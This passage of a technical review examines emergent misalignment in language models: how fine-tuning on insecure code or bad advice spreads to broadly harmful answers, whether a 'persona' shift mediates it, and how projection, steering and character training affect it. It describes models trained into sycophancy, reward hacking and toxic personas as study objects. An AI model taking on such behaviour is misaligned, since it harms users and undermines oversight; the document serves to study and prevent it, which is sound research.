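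*Context Awareness* concludes that any stable character gives some protection. But the scores are so similar that the extra training itself could have protected the models, whatever character it taught. The experiment had no control model that received the same amount of training toward no particular character. Extra training might also slow down learning of the harmful task. This could make a model look resistant, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code usually appears only after a model has learned most of the task. Some of the differences are also small. The gap between 7.0% and 6.0% is about one standard error even if we count all 1,200 answers per model as independent, which they may not be, because they came from only three fine-tunes.

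The characters mattered much more in Llama-3.1-8B. After harmful fine-tuning, none of the answers from the goodness and loving models scored 30 or lower, while 17.2% of the sarcastic model's answers did. The effect of a character therefore seems to depend on the underlying model. However, a judge might give a sarcastic model low scores even before harmful fine-tuning. We would need the sarcastic model's rate after control training to know how much the harmful data contributed to that 17.2%.

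The experiment also provides some evidence that character training limits the persona shift. During harmful fine-tuning, the goodness model's activations moved more slowly along a misalignment direction than the untrained model's did, and leveled off at a lower value. But the researchers defined this direction by how the untrained model changed, so a model that became misaligned in a different direction would also seem to have moved less.

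In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled for extra training, but they studied a different kind of spread. They fine-tuned models to show a behavior under one system prompt, then measured how often it appeared under others. Narrowness is the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under the other prompts. They propose that a default persona influences the model's behavior under every prompt, so a behavior should spread further if the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default.

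To test this, they first used unrelated web text to train the model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no special prompt. They then taught it new behaviors. As a control, other models learned to respond under an "echo" prompt as they would under an "amnesiac" one.

| First stage of training | Distance from default persona | Narrowness, mentioning goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
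|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful toward default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Echo toward amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The control training hardly changed the distance from the default persona, but it reduced the narrowness of sycophancy by 9.1 points. This is almost half of the 20.4-point reduction from training the playful prompt toward the default, so extra training alone may explain much of that result. Extra training does not explain the result for reward hacking, because reward hacking became narrower after the control training.

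Zhao and colleagues also found that an ordinary fine-tune with no special prompt made behaviors taught later spread further. Narrowness fell most when both stages taught the same behavior, from 63.5 to 4.8 for mentioning goblins. But a model that already mentions goblins under every prompt would have low narrowness even if the first stage had not changed the effect of the second.

### Predicting which questions go wrong

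Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's state before harmful fine-tuning predicts which questions will get harmful answers afterward. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, using LoRA. For each test question i, they took the activations a_i that the prompt alone produced before fine-tuning. They measured how strongly these lay along 150 random directions d_j, using the squared projections

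(a_i · d_j)².

They then used lasso, a form of linear regression that drops unhelpful predictors, to predict each question's average harmlessness score (0 to 100) after fine-tuning.

On questions left out of the fit, the predictions explained 46–52% of the variance in scores for a model trained on risky financial advice and 22–38% for one trained on insecure code. Both models were tested on the same 320 questions about harm. The predictions had a typical error of 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average score. When the researchers shuffled the scores among questions, the predictive power disappeared.

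These results show that the scores are partly predictable, but not that the prior persona affects them. Each prediction compared different questions put to one model, so the prior persona never varied. The activations also encode what a question is about, and a question about hurting someone gives the model more opportunity to answer harmfully than one about dinner guests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites another such predictor, a prompt's distance from the training data. A useful check would be to predict the same scores with activations from an unrelated family of models. If those worked equally well, the predictions would probably depend on the questions' content rather than anything particular to the starting model.

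Zhang and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the pretrained model, which had no instruction or safety training. Across questions, the correlation between the models' average harmlessness scores was about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variance. For the spread of scores within each question, the correlation was about 0.2.

Individual questions show why the correlation is weak. The following scores are for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where a higher score means less harmful answers.

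| Question | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed up with husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |
| Making money quickly, code format | 95.7 | 100.0 | 73.7 |

Harmful fine-tuning did not simply bring back the pretrained model's behavior. Before instruction tuning, the question about the husband got more harmful answers than the question about money, but the order was reversed after fine-tuning on insecure code. The data also matter, because training one model on different harmful datasets gave different scores on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues note that the scores would have been almost the same if the prior determined everything.

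### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

The persona selection account gives a reason why the prior might matter. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters that the Assistant might be. Each training example then serves as evidence. It raises the weight of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the weight of those who would not. For two characters, malicious and careful, we can write this as Bayes's rule:

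odds after training = odds before training × Π p(y_i | x_i, malicious) / p(y_i | x_i, careful),

where the product runs over the training examples.

Suppose the malicious character has a weight of 0.1% in one starting model and 1% in another. If the training data are 500 times as probable under the malicious character, its weight rises to 33% in the first model and 83% in the second. If they are a million times as probable, it rises to at least 99.9% in both. The prior would therefore moderate the effect of the data strongly when the evidence is modest and hardly at all when it is overwhelming. In log odds, the prior would not moderate the effect at all, because the same data add the same amount to every prior.

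This could explain why pretraining did not protect models in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, since thousands of harmful examples may overwhelm a good prior. But the formula cannot literally describe fine-tuning. That many examples should make the malicious character almost certain, yet fine-tuned models still give mostly aligned answers in many experiments.

The prior can have a lasting effect if several characters explain the data equally well. A malicious programmer and a careless one might write the same insecure code, so no amount of that code would change their relative weights. Pretraining on stories about well-behaved AIs may add weight to characters who would never write such code, without changing the relative weights of those who would. If so, stories about careless but well-meaning AIs might protect a model better. Researchers could test this by pretraining a model on such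 stories and then fine-tuning it on insecure code.

The account is hard to refute without a separate measure of the prior. Training on insecure code might make either a sarcastic or a malicious character more likely, and either could fit the results after training. Nadaf found a persona subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that researchers could measure part of the prior in advance. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI assistant's behavior its persona explains, and therefore how large the direct effect of a fine-tune might be.

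### Why the prior has no natural direct effect of its own

The definition of a natural direct effect does not help with the prior persona, P, because P has the same value under both exposures:

P(1) = P(0) = P, and therefore Y(1, P(0)) = Y(1).

The "indirect effect" through the prior would be zero and the "direct effect" would equal the total effect, however important the prior was. To get any other answer, we would have to substitute a different prior by using a different starting model, which would test for moderation.

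### A cleaner test of moderation

To isolate the effect of the prior persona, researchers need starting models that differ in character and as little else as possible. They could make and test these models as follows.

1. Take one checkpoint and train copies of it toward two different characters, with a third set of copies as a neutral control. Use the same number of examples and training steps throughout, and keep the format of the replies the same.
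2. Repeat this with several versions of each constitution and several seeds.
3. Check that the resulting models have similar capabilities, and similar refusal rates if refusal is not part of the character under study.
4. Fine-tune each model separately on the same fixed file of bad data and on its matched control, using supervised fine-tuning.
5. Compare the data effects on the same questions, and check whether the models learned the harmful task equally well.

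The sample size for the moderating effect is the number of separately made starting models. Ten fine-tunes of a single goodness model would show how much the results vary between fine-tuning runs, but not whether another goodness model would respond the same way.

To tell whether the prior changed the size of the shift or the response to it, researchers could measure the persona shift in each run, then add a shift of the same size to every starting model and measure the change in behavior. This requires a persona direction that means the same thing in every model. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues) found that the arrangement of personality directions stays very stable through harmful fine-tuning, and that directions from the starting model still control misalignment afterward. This supports using one direction before and after a fine-tune, but character training might change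 the directions themselves. Researchers should therefore check that a direction taken from one starting model also changes behavior as expected in the others.

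## What counts as the persona, and whether it is one variable

To split an effect into the part that passes through the persona and the part that doesn't, a researcher needs a persona coordinate that can be measured in every run and set to a chosen value. Researchers build candidates in at least four ways. The choice among them matters little if they all track one variable, but otherwise the size of the effect through the persona depends on which candidate the analysis uses.

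### Features that grow during fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The directions d_i, called features, are fixed, and nearly all the strengths a_i are zero for any one token. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, then searched for features involved in misalignment.

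1. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning and averaged each feature's strength.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had grown, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts that activated each remaining feature most.

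The strongest was the toxic persona feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Most of the others concern sarcasm or fiction.

Steps 2 and 3 select features that the data change and that affect the outcome. These are the two links of a causal chain, so finding both in the selected features is partly a result of how they were selected. Estimating the mediated share would require new prompts and new fine-tunes.

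Vetter and colleagues measured each feature's growth against a matched control, a model fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, instead of against the original model. A feature's rank by growth was unrelated to how well it steered the model, and only about 20% of the candidate features they picked by meaning could induce misalignment.

### Contrasting prompts and contrasting answers

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which require no harmful fine-tune. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapt their recipe. The researcher writes instructions that bring out a trait, such as evil, and others that suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under five phrasings of the instruction, and a judge discards answers that are incoherent or out of character. The vector is the difference between the average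 activations over the remaining answers:

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite).

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists seven traits with such vectors in two models, including evil, sycophancy and humor.

The vectors still work when the extraction method varies somewhat. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that they stay effective when different language models write the contrasting prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, from dialogues and from stories. Each raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points out of 100, but the three methods brought out different facets of evil.

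Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead start from a model that is already misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, write out a version of this method. The model reads a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of N = 50 questions, and the direction is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σ (h̄_i(misaligned) − h̄_i(aligned)).

They acknowledge that this direction may also encode differences in content or style. The outcome also helps define the mediator, which is a problem for mediation analysis because a high coordinate may simply reflect that the answer is already harmful. Measuring the coordinate on the prompt, before the model has written anything, would reduce this problem.

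Nadaf had the model read the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the text was the same, any difference in activations reflects who the model was told is speaking. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in each of four subjects.

| Candidate | Activations compared | Requires a harmful fine-tune | What else it may capture |
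|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | Same prompts, before and after fine-tuning | Yes | Other effects of fine-tuning |
| Persona vector | Answers under opposite instructions | No | Wording, and the act of playing a role |
| Mean difference | Misaligned and aligned answers | Yes | Content, style and the outcome itself |
| Nadaf's subspace | One text under two descriptions of the speaker | No | Strength of the Assistant character |

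The last entry is based on a measured average cosine similarity of 0.57 between Nadaf's directions and a direction that tracks the Assistant character. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Setting this coordinate may therefore also change how strongly the model acts as an assistant.

### Where the features come from

Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, for text that activated the features. The documents came from an open pretraining corpus, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. Some features responded most to text about villains, domination or coercive control. Others responded to sarcasm, or to text about getting around restrictions, whatever the subject.

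Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature made that feature grow in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written documents like these did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic pairs with the same content did. In Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuning on cleaned-up documents gave a misalignment rate of 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. The synthetic pairs gave a rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for synthetic pairs made from random documents.

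A feature can evidently grow without producing much coherent misalignment. The growth may have been smaller after training on documents, or the incoherence may have hidden its effect. If neither is true, the feature's effect depends on how training raised it, which would violate the consistency assumption.

Persona vectors also appear to form during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors for the same traits, so quite different directions can steer one model toward the same trait, such as evil.

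### Convergence among models trained on advice

The best evidence for a single variable comes from models trained on different kinds of bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues extracted mean-difference directions from such models and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 among the activation shifts produced by training a model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Training on bad financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more probable, and training on bad medical advice had a weaker effect of the same kind on financial questions.

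Haseeb and Tahir found signs that the models share components as well as directions. They ranked 368 attention heads in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B by how far each head moved the activations along that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas unrelated rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average. They then transplanted the three heads' outputs from one model into another. On average, the transplants restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. Some of the agreement may arise because all three directions came from the same answers, which the medical model had written.

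Even among these models the shift has several components. Wang and colleagues found that obviously wrong advice mainly activated two sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature could increase factual errors. Two runs could therefore have the same toxic persona coordinate and still misbehave differently.

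### Distance from the training data

In all the advice datasets, a user asks what to do and the assistant gives bad advice, so the datasets share a format as well as a theme. Li and colleagues argue that much of the apparent convergence depends on this similarity, and that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data.

They fully fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each of 822 prompts from real chatbot users, they measured the distance from the training data in the original model's activations:

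distance(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), ā_train),

where a(x) is the activation for the prompt and ā_train is the average over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge scored the answers for evil. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

The figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model. Open-ended prompts also tend to be closer to the advice datasets and to allow more harmful answers. This does not explain the result for insecure code, however.

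They then compared fine-tuning with two other ways of making a model behave badly. On 2,000 unfiltered prompts, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 across four models fine-tuned on insecure code. For the original models, it averaged −0.08 with a system prompt instructing them to be evil and +0.43 after eight examples of evil answers. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. However, the results varied considerably between models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation with the evil system prompt was −0.66, about the same as with fine-tuning.

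These results count against a persona shift that is equal on every prompt, but not against persona mediation. A prompt's distance is fixed before fine-tuning, so it is a moderator. Bad data could shift the persona far on nearby prompts and hardly at all on distant ones. The mediator would then be a function M(x) of the prompt, so two runs with the same average coordinate could have shifted on different questions. The results also suggest that a persona set by a prompt and one set by training are different versions of the mediator, since they produce harmful answers to different questions. This matters most for persona vectors, which researchers build from prompts.

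### Code and advice

To test the role of format, Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping their content. For example, they turned a medical question about blood donation into a function to complete, with inputs such as whether the patient had started a new exercise routine. They also rewrote the insecure code as advice. Changing the format lowered misalignment in every comparison, by an average of 52.5%. Some of that reduction may again be due to models answering test questions in code.

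They also compared mean-difference directions from models trained on different datasets, averaging the cosine similarity over all layers.

| Model | Training datasets | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
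| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

The fifth row is the most informative because its two datasets have the same content. Changing the format alone lowered the similarity to 0.46. The training method cannot explain the contrast between code and advice, because these models were all fully fine-tuned.

Removing the wrong direction can increase misalignment. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A researcher who treated both directions as "the persona" would get indirect effects of opposite sign. The comparison covers one model and had no random direction as a control, so the increase might be a side effect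 of removing an active direction, but even then the two interventions would not be interchangeable.

Nadaf's results seem to conflict with this, because the shared part of the four subspaces captured 89% of the code subspace, almost as much as it captured of the others. But Nadaf compared readings of identical text, so the format canceled out. A mean difference is computed from different answers, and a model trained on code may write misaligned answers that look different from those of a model trained on advice. The low similarities may reflect the format of the answers more than their character. Extracting Nadaf's subspace from the original models and measuring how far each of Li's fine-tunes moved along it would help settle this.

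The mean-difference coordinate does not reliably predict behavior, even within one question. Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight standard questions or appended random tokens to them, which changed how evil the answers were. Across six tests, the correlation between the coordinate and the evil score ranged from −0.06 to 0.69.

Some harmful spillover may occur without a general change of character. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on appropriate answers about choosing animals by sex for breeding. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality among people rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, but the rate on the eight standard questions never exceeded 2%. Bakman and colleagues also isolated a separate vector for the misaligned behavior in each subject they studied. A general persona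 coordinate could miss this kind of spillover, which an analysis would then count as a direct effect.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering cannot settle which direction is the real one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For a small steering strength α, adding a vector v to the activations changes the model's output scores by approximately

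αJv,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. When such a v₀ exists, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

The same study also tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with them produced trait scores that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

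The experiments show a weaker kind of equivalence than the proof. The perpendicular vector changed the output scores for the next token 54% to 105% as much as the steering itself did. The outputs therefore differed, but in ways the trait classifiers did not detect. Two nearly opposite vectors could also get similar trait scores because neither has much effect on the trait.

Still, the result matters for mediation because measuring the coordinate along a direction differs from steering with that direction. Suppose that activations have two components and only the first affects misalignment. Steering with v = (1, 0) or w = (1, 1) then has exactly the same effect on misalignment, so no steering experiment could tell them apart. Now suppose that bad data move the activations by (1, −1). The coordinate along v rises by 1, and holding it at its control value removes all the added misalignment,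 so the mediated share is 100%. The coordinate along w changes by 1 − 1 = 0, so it is already at its control value and the mediated share is 0%.

### When the characters themselves deteriorate

All these candidates rest on the assumption that fine-tuning moves the model among characters it can still represent. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

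Four models answered a 30-item moral questionnaire while playing 100 characters, with each item repeated 10 times. After training on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the rating scale more often. GPT-4o did so in 73% of answers, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after training on secure code. The models also answered repeated items less consistently. Their consistency score fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general. Their general knowledge showed no statistically detectable decline.

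The behavioral results do not all point to characters merging. Average answers actually differed more between characters after insecure code, by 70%, because answers moved to opposite ends of the scale. Costa and Vicente read this as a cruder, more binary portrayal. Their more direct evidence comes from the activations of Qwen3-235B under 1,000 character descriptions. They measured the number of directions along which the characters effectively vary:

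PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is equal along k directions and zero elsewhere, PR is k. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tunes was only half a point, and there was just one training run for each.

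Adding the same vector to every character's activations leaves PR unchanged, so no coordinate along a single direction can represent this kind of collapse. If collapse contributes to misalignment, an experiment that holds the persona coordinate at its control value would not remove that contribution and would include it in the direct effect. It is unknown whether collapse does contribute, because Costa and Vicente measured it but did not intervene on it.

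### Naming the mediator

The natural indirect effect has no definite value until a researcher specifies the direction or subspace that represents the persona, the layers and prompts at which to measure it, and how to set it. It is best to make these choices before seeing the outcomes, because a search over thousands of features will, by chance, find some that appear to mediate the effect.

One response to the disagreement is to treat several candidates as a joint mediator, for example the toxic persona feature, the sarcasm features and a measure of collapse. This would avoid having to decide which is the real persona and would remove the confounding among them. But a larger set of directions captures more of the effect whatever the directions mean. In the extreme case, setting every activation at every layer to its control value would restore the control model's answers exactly, and the mediated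 share would be 100%. A high share is evidence about character only if it comes from a few directions, and if random directions that carry as much of the variation in the activations give a much lower share.

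## Blocking the persona during training

An experiment by Nadaf is the closest researchers have come to measuring mediation during training. Nadaf saved the persona subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, then blocked it while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice.

### Removing the subspace

Nadaf intervened at layers 18, 24 and 30. At each of these, the subspace has at most four of the 5,120 dimensions. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the intervention replaces the activation h at every token with

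h′ = h − QQᵀh.

Here Qᵀh is the set of persona coordinates, and subtracting QQᵀh sets them all to zero. The gradient passes backward through the same operation, so earlier layers receive no signal to change those coordinates. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the test shows what the weights had learned, not how the projection affects answers.

The table gives the main results alongside those of three related interventions. Each has its own control, because the training setups differed.

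| Intervention on the persona subspace | Misalignment rate | Without the intervention | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Removed from the weight gradient throughout training | 26.6% | 26.7% | not reported |
| Removed only while a finished model answers | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Added to the original model, strongest usable dose | 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

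The first row pools three seeds and 2,100 answers to 83 questions. The projected model gave no misaligned answers at any of four checkpoints, while the ordinary run had reached a misalignment rate of 30.0% a quarter of the way through. After a second pass through the data, the rates were 0.02% with projection and 25.3% without it, so projection did not merely delay the misalignment. Projection also prevented misalignment from training on extreme-sports advice, which otherwise produced a rate of 25.9%. The subspace's overlap with the Assistant direction does not explain the result, since the rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf first removed that overlap from the subspace.

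The random control is a limited comparison because four random directions carry on average only 4/5,120, or about 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, while the persona subspace carries much more. Removing any four directions that carry a large share might disrupt training just as badly, and Nadaf acknowledges that there is no control for this. The experiment also used the same random subspace for all three seeds.

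### Zero is not the control value

Projection sets the persona coordinates to one fixed value, so the result bears on a controlled direct effect. Nadaf also applied the projection during a harmless fine-tune, which again gave no misaligned answers. The estimate is therefore

CDE(0) = E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)] = 0.0 − 0.0 = 0 points.

With the coordinates at zero throughout training, the bad data caused no measurable spillover.

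This estimate would equal the natural direct effect if the coordinates were also zero under harmless data, but they probably are not. Before training, Nadaf checked how strongly the original model's activations on the test prompts lay along the subspace, and found a large enough component that setting the coordinates to zero meaningfully changes even the well-behaved model's activations.

Holding the coordinates at zero instead of at their control values could change the estimate of how much the persona shift mediates. If the bad data caused 5% misalignment with the coordinates at their control values but none with them at zero, the controlled direct effect at zero would be 0, while the pure direct effect would be 5 points. The persona shift would mediate 22.7 of the 27.7 points, or 82% of the effect instead of all of it. Nadaf's data are compatible with this split and many others. Copying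 the coordinates from a control run, as in the twin-run design, would distinguish between them.

The experiment also differs from a full controlled direct effect because the coordinates could move again at test time. Like a fixed inoculation prompt, the projection was present only during training, so conditionalization could have hidden the bad advice at test time. Retesting the model with the projection on would check for this. The random projection did not protect the model, which is some evidence against conditionalization, but it removed so small a component that the model may have had little to associate with the bad advice.

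### Whether the model learned the task

The more serious problem is that the projected model also stopped giving bad financial advice. Nadaf measured adherence, the share of answers on the training subject that show the trained behavior. Adherence fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had decided beforehand that a successful intervention could lower it by at most 5 points. With the random subspace, adherence was 0.894.

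If projection kept the model from learning anything from the bad data, it blocked the exposure itself rather than a pathway leading from it. The spillover would then disappear whether or not the persona normally mediates it, so its disappearance would not be evidence of mediation.

Nadaf replies that the judge's alignment score determines both measures, with a cutoff of 50 for adherence and 30 for broad misalignment. Any intervention that raises alignment scores everywhere must therefore lower adherence to bad advice, so the collapse is not independent evidence of damage. Nadaf applies the same reasoning to an apparently favorable result, the harmless fine-tune's perfect adherence under projection, which higher alignment scores would also have guaranteed. Nadaf also suggests that being a reckless adviser may be part of the misaligned persona, in which case no intervention could remove the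 persona and keep the reckless advice.

The reply shows that the drop in adherence is a poor measure of lost ability, but not that the exposure worked. The projected model gave no reckless financial advice on any scale, either because the persona carries both kinds of misbehavior or because the training failed. A different kind of measure could distinguish these explanations. For example, a researcher could check how much training raised the probability the model assigns to unseen replies from the training set, or ask the model to play a reckless adviser. Nadaf did not run a role-playing test on this model.

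### Blocking the persona while keeping the skill

The problem is easier to avoid with insecure code, because researchers can score the code's security separately from the alignment of prose. Drake and Eberstadt removed a single persona direction from layers 49 to 53 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct throughout LoRA training on insecure code, then tested the model without the intervention. The table gives the misalignment rates.

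| Seed | Ordinary training | Persona direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 1.62% | 4.38% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 0.75% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 1.12% | 6.00% |

On average, removing the persona direction lowered the misalignment rate by 77%. The model still learned much of the narrow behavior, since 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% when a random direction was removed instead. This makes the result better evidence than Nadaf's larger reduction that the persona mediates part of the effect. The remaining misalignment could have bypassed the persona or come from parts of it that lie along other directions.

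Drake and Eberstadt present their method as a variant of concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025).

1. Fine-tune the model on the bad data until it is misaligned.
2. Find the main directions in which its activations differ from the original model's, using either principal components or a sparse autoencoder.
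3. Have someone interpret these directions and pick out the ones that represent unwanted concepts.
4. Fine-tune the original model again with the chosen directions projected out, then test it without the projection.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The third step is essential. Nadaf reports that removing the leading principal components without interpreting them also eliminated the misalignment, but destroyed performance on the intended task. Breaking the training can therefore easily produce a misalignment rate of zero, which is weak evidence about mediation unless the researcher also shows that the model learned the task.

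A developer who can edit the data may not need this method, since adding 100 harmless examples to the training set achieved the same result.

### Blocking the weights instead

Nadaf's second intervention left the activations alone and filtered the weight updates. In LoRA's product BA, B determines which directions in the activations the addition can write to. If the columns of U span the persona directions, the filter replaces the gradient for B at each step with

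(I − UUᵀ)∇B.

Filtering out the part of the gradient along the persona directions made little difference. With the filter, the misalignment rate was 26.6% and adherence was 0.819; without it, they were 26.7% and 0.801. The opposite filter, which kept only that part of the gradient, lowered misalignment to 11.5% and adherence to 0.507.

The filter did not hold the mediator fixed, so the null result is not evidence against mediation. The filter kept the new weights from writing directly along the persona directions, but the model's original weights already write along them. Training can change the inputs to those original weights and so raise the persona coordinates indirectly. To block a persona shift, a researcher has to control the activations themselves or check that the coordinates have not moved.

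Nadaf also tried to remove the persona by editing weights outside training, in three ways.

- **Removing a separate misaligned disposition.** Nadaf looked for a direction that represents a misaligned assistant but not the ability to portray a bad character, and removed it from the original model's weights. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 on the log-probability margin, and its ability to portray a bad character fell by 0.46.
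- **Removing the persona part of a harmful adapter.** The part of the weight change along the persona directions was only about 0.3% of the total. Taking it out did not reduce misalignment selectively in any of three adapters.
- **Removing the persona directions from the original model's output matrices.** Nadaf then added the persona back to the activations to see how much it took to restore the misaligned preference. It took the same dose as in the unedited model. About 97% of a newly extracted persona direction also lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

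These results are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because all the edits translated the persona directions into weights in the same simple way, and Nadaf scored them by log-probabilities without generating any answers. The last test was also hard to pass, because adding the persona to the activations bypasses the weights that would normally write it there. The edit covered only three of the 48 layers, so the others could still write in the same directions.

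A constraint built from weights did slightly better during training. Nadaf found the directions in which three misaligned models' weights had changed most and kept a new fine-tune from changing its weights in those directions. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, while the margin for portraying a bad author on request dropped from 9.31 to 3.50.

### Removing or adding the persona without training

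Projecting the subspace out of a finished model only while it answered removed 36% of its misalignment, with a confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Blocking the subspace during training removed much more, and Nadaf offers two explanations for the difference. The trained model may also express its misalignment through other routes, or projection may be a weaker intervention on a finished model. The lost adherence suggests a third explanation, that blocking during training prevented changes of every kind, including some unrelated to the persona.

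The last intervention involved no fine-tuning at all. Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction u to the original model's activations at the same three layers:

h′ = h + αsu,

where s is the typical length of an activation at that layer. A dose of α = 0.30 therefore moves the activation by 30% of its usual length.

| Dose α | Misalignment rate | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
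| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98% |

A random direction of the same length caused no misalignment at any of these doses. With the persona direction at α = 0.50, only 4.7% of answers were coherent, so higher doses are uninformative.

At the strongest usable dose, the injected model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that vectors taken from models trained on insecure code caused more misalignment than the training itself did. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect.

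These experiments show that a persona shift can cause broad misalignment without any bad data. They do not give the pure indirect effect, because that requires adding a shift equal to the one the bad data produce. The estimate depends heavily on the size of that shift. If training moves the persona by the equivalent of α = 0.20, the shift alone would cause 5.6 points of misalignment, or 20% of the 27.7-point effect. The share rises to 71% at 0.25 and exceeds 100% at 0.30. Choosing a dose near 0.27 because it closely reproduces the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate would assume that the persona shift explains the whole effect. The dose has to come from measuring the shift in the fine-tuned model, ideally on the same text.

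### Why steering toward a trait can prevent it

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, does the opposite of projection. The researcher adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, to the activations during training and stops adding it afterward. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares this to inoculation prompting, which also pushes the model toward the bad behavior during training.

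A simple model shows why this can work. Let c be the model's own persona coordinate, which starts at 0, and let c* be the value that makes the bad replies easiest to predict. Suppose that the training loss is

L(c) = ½(c − c*)².

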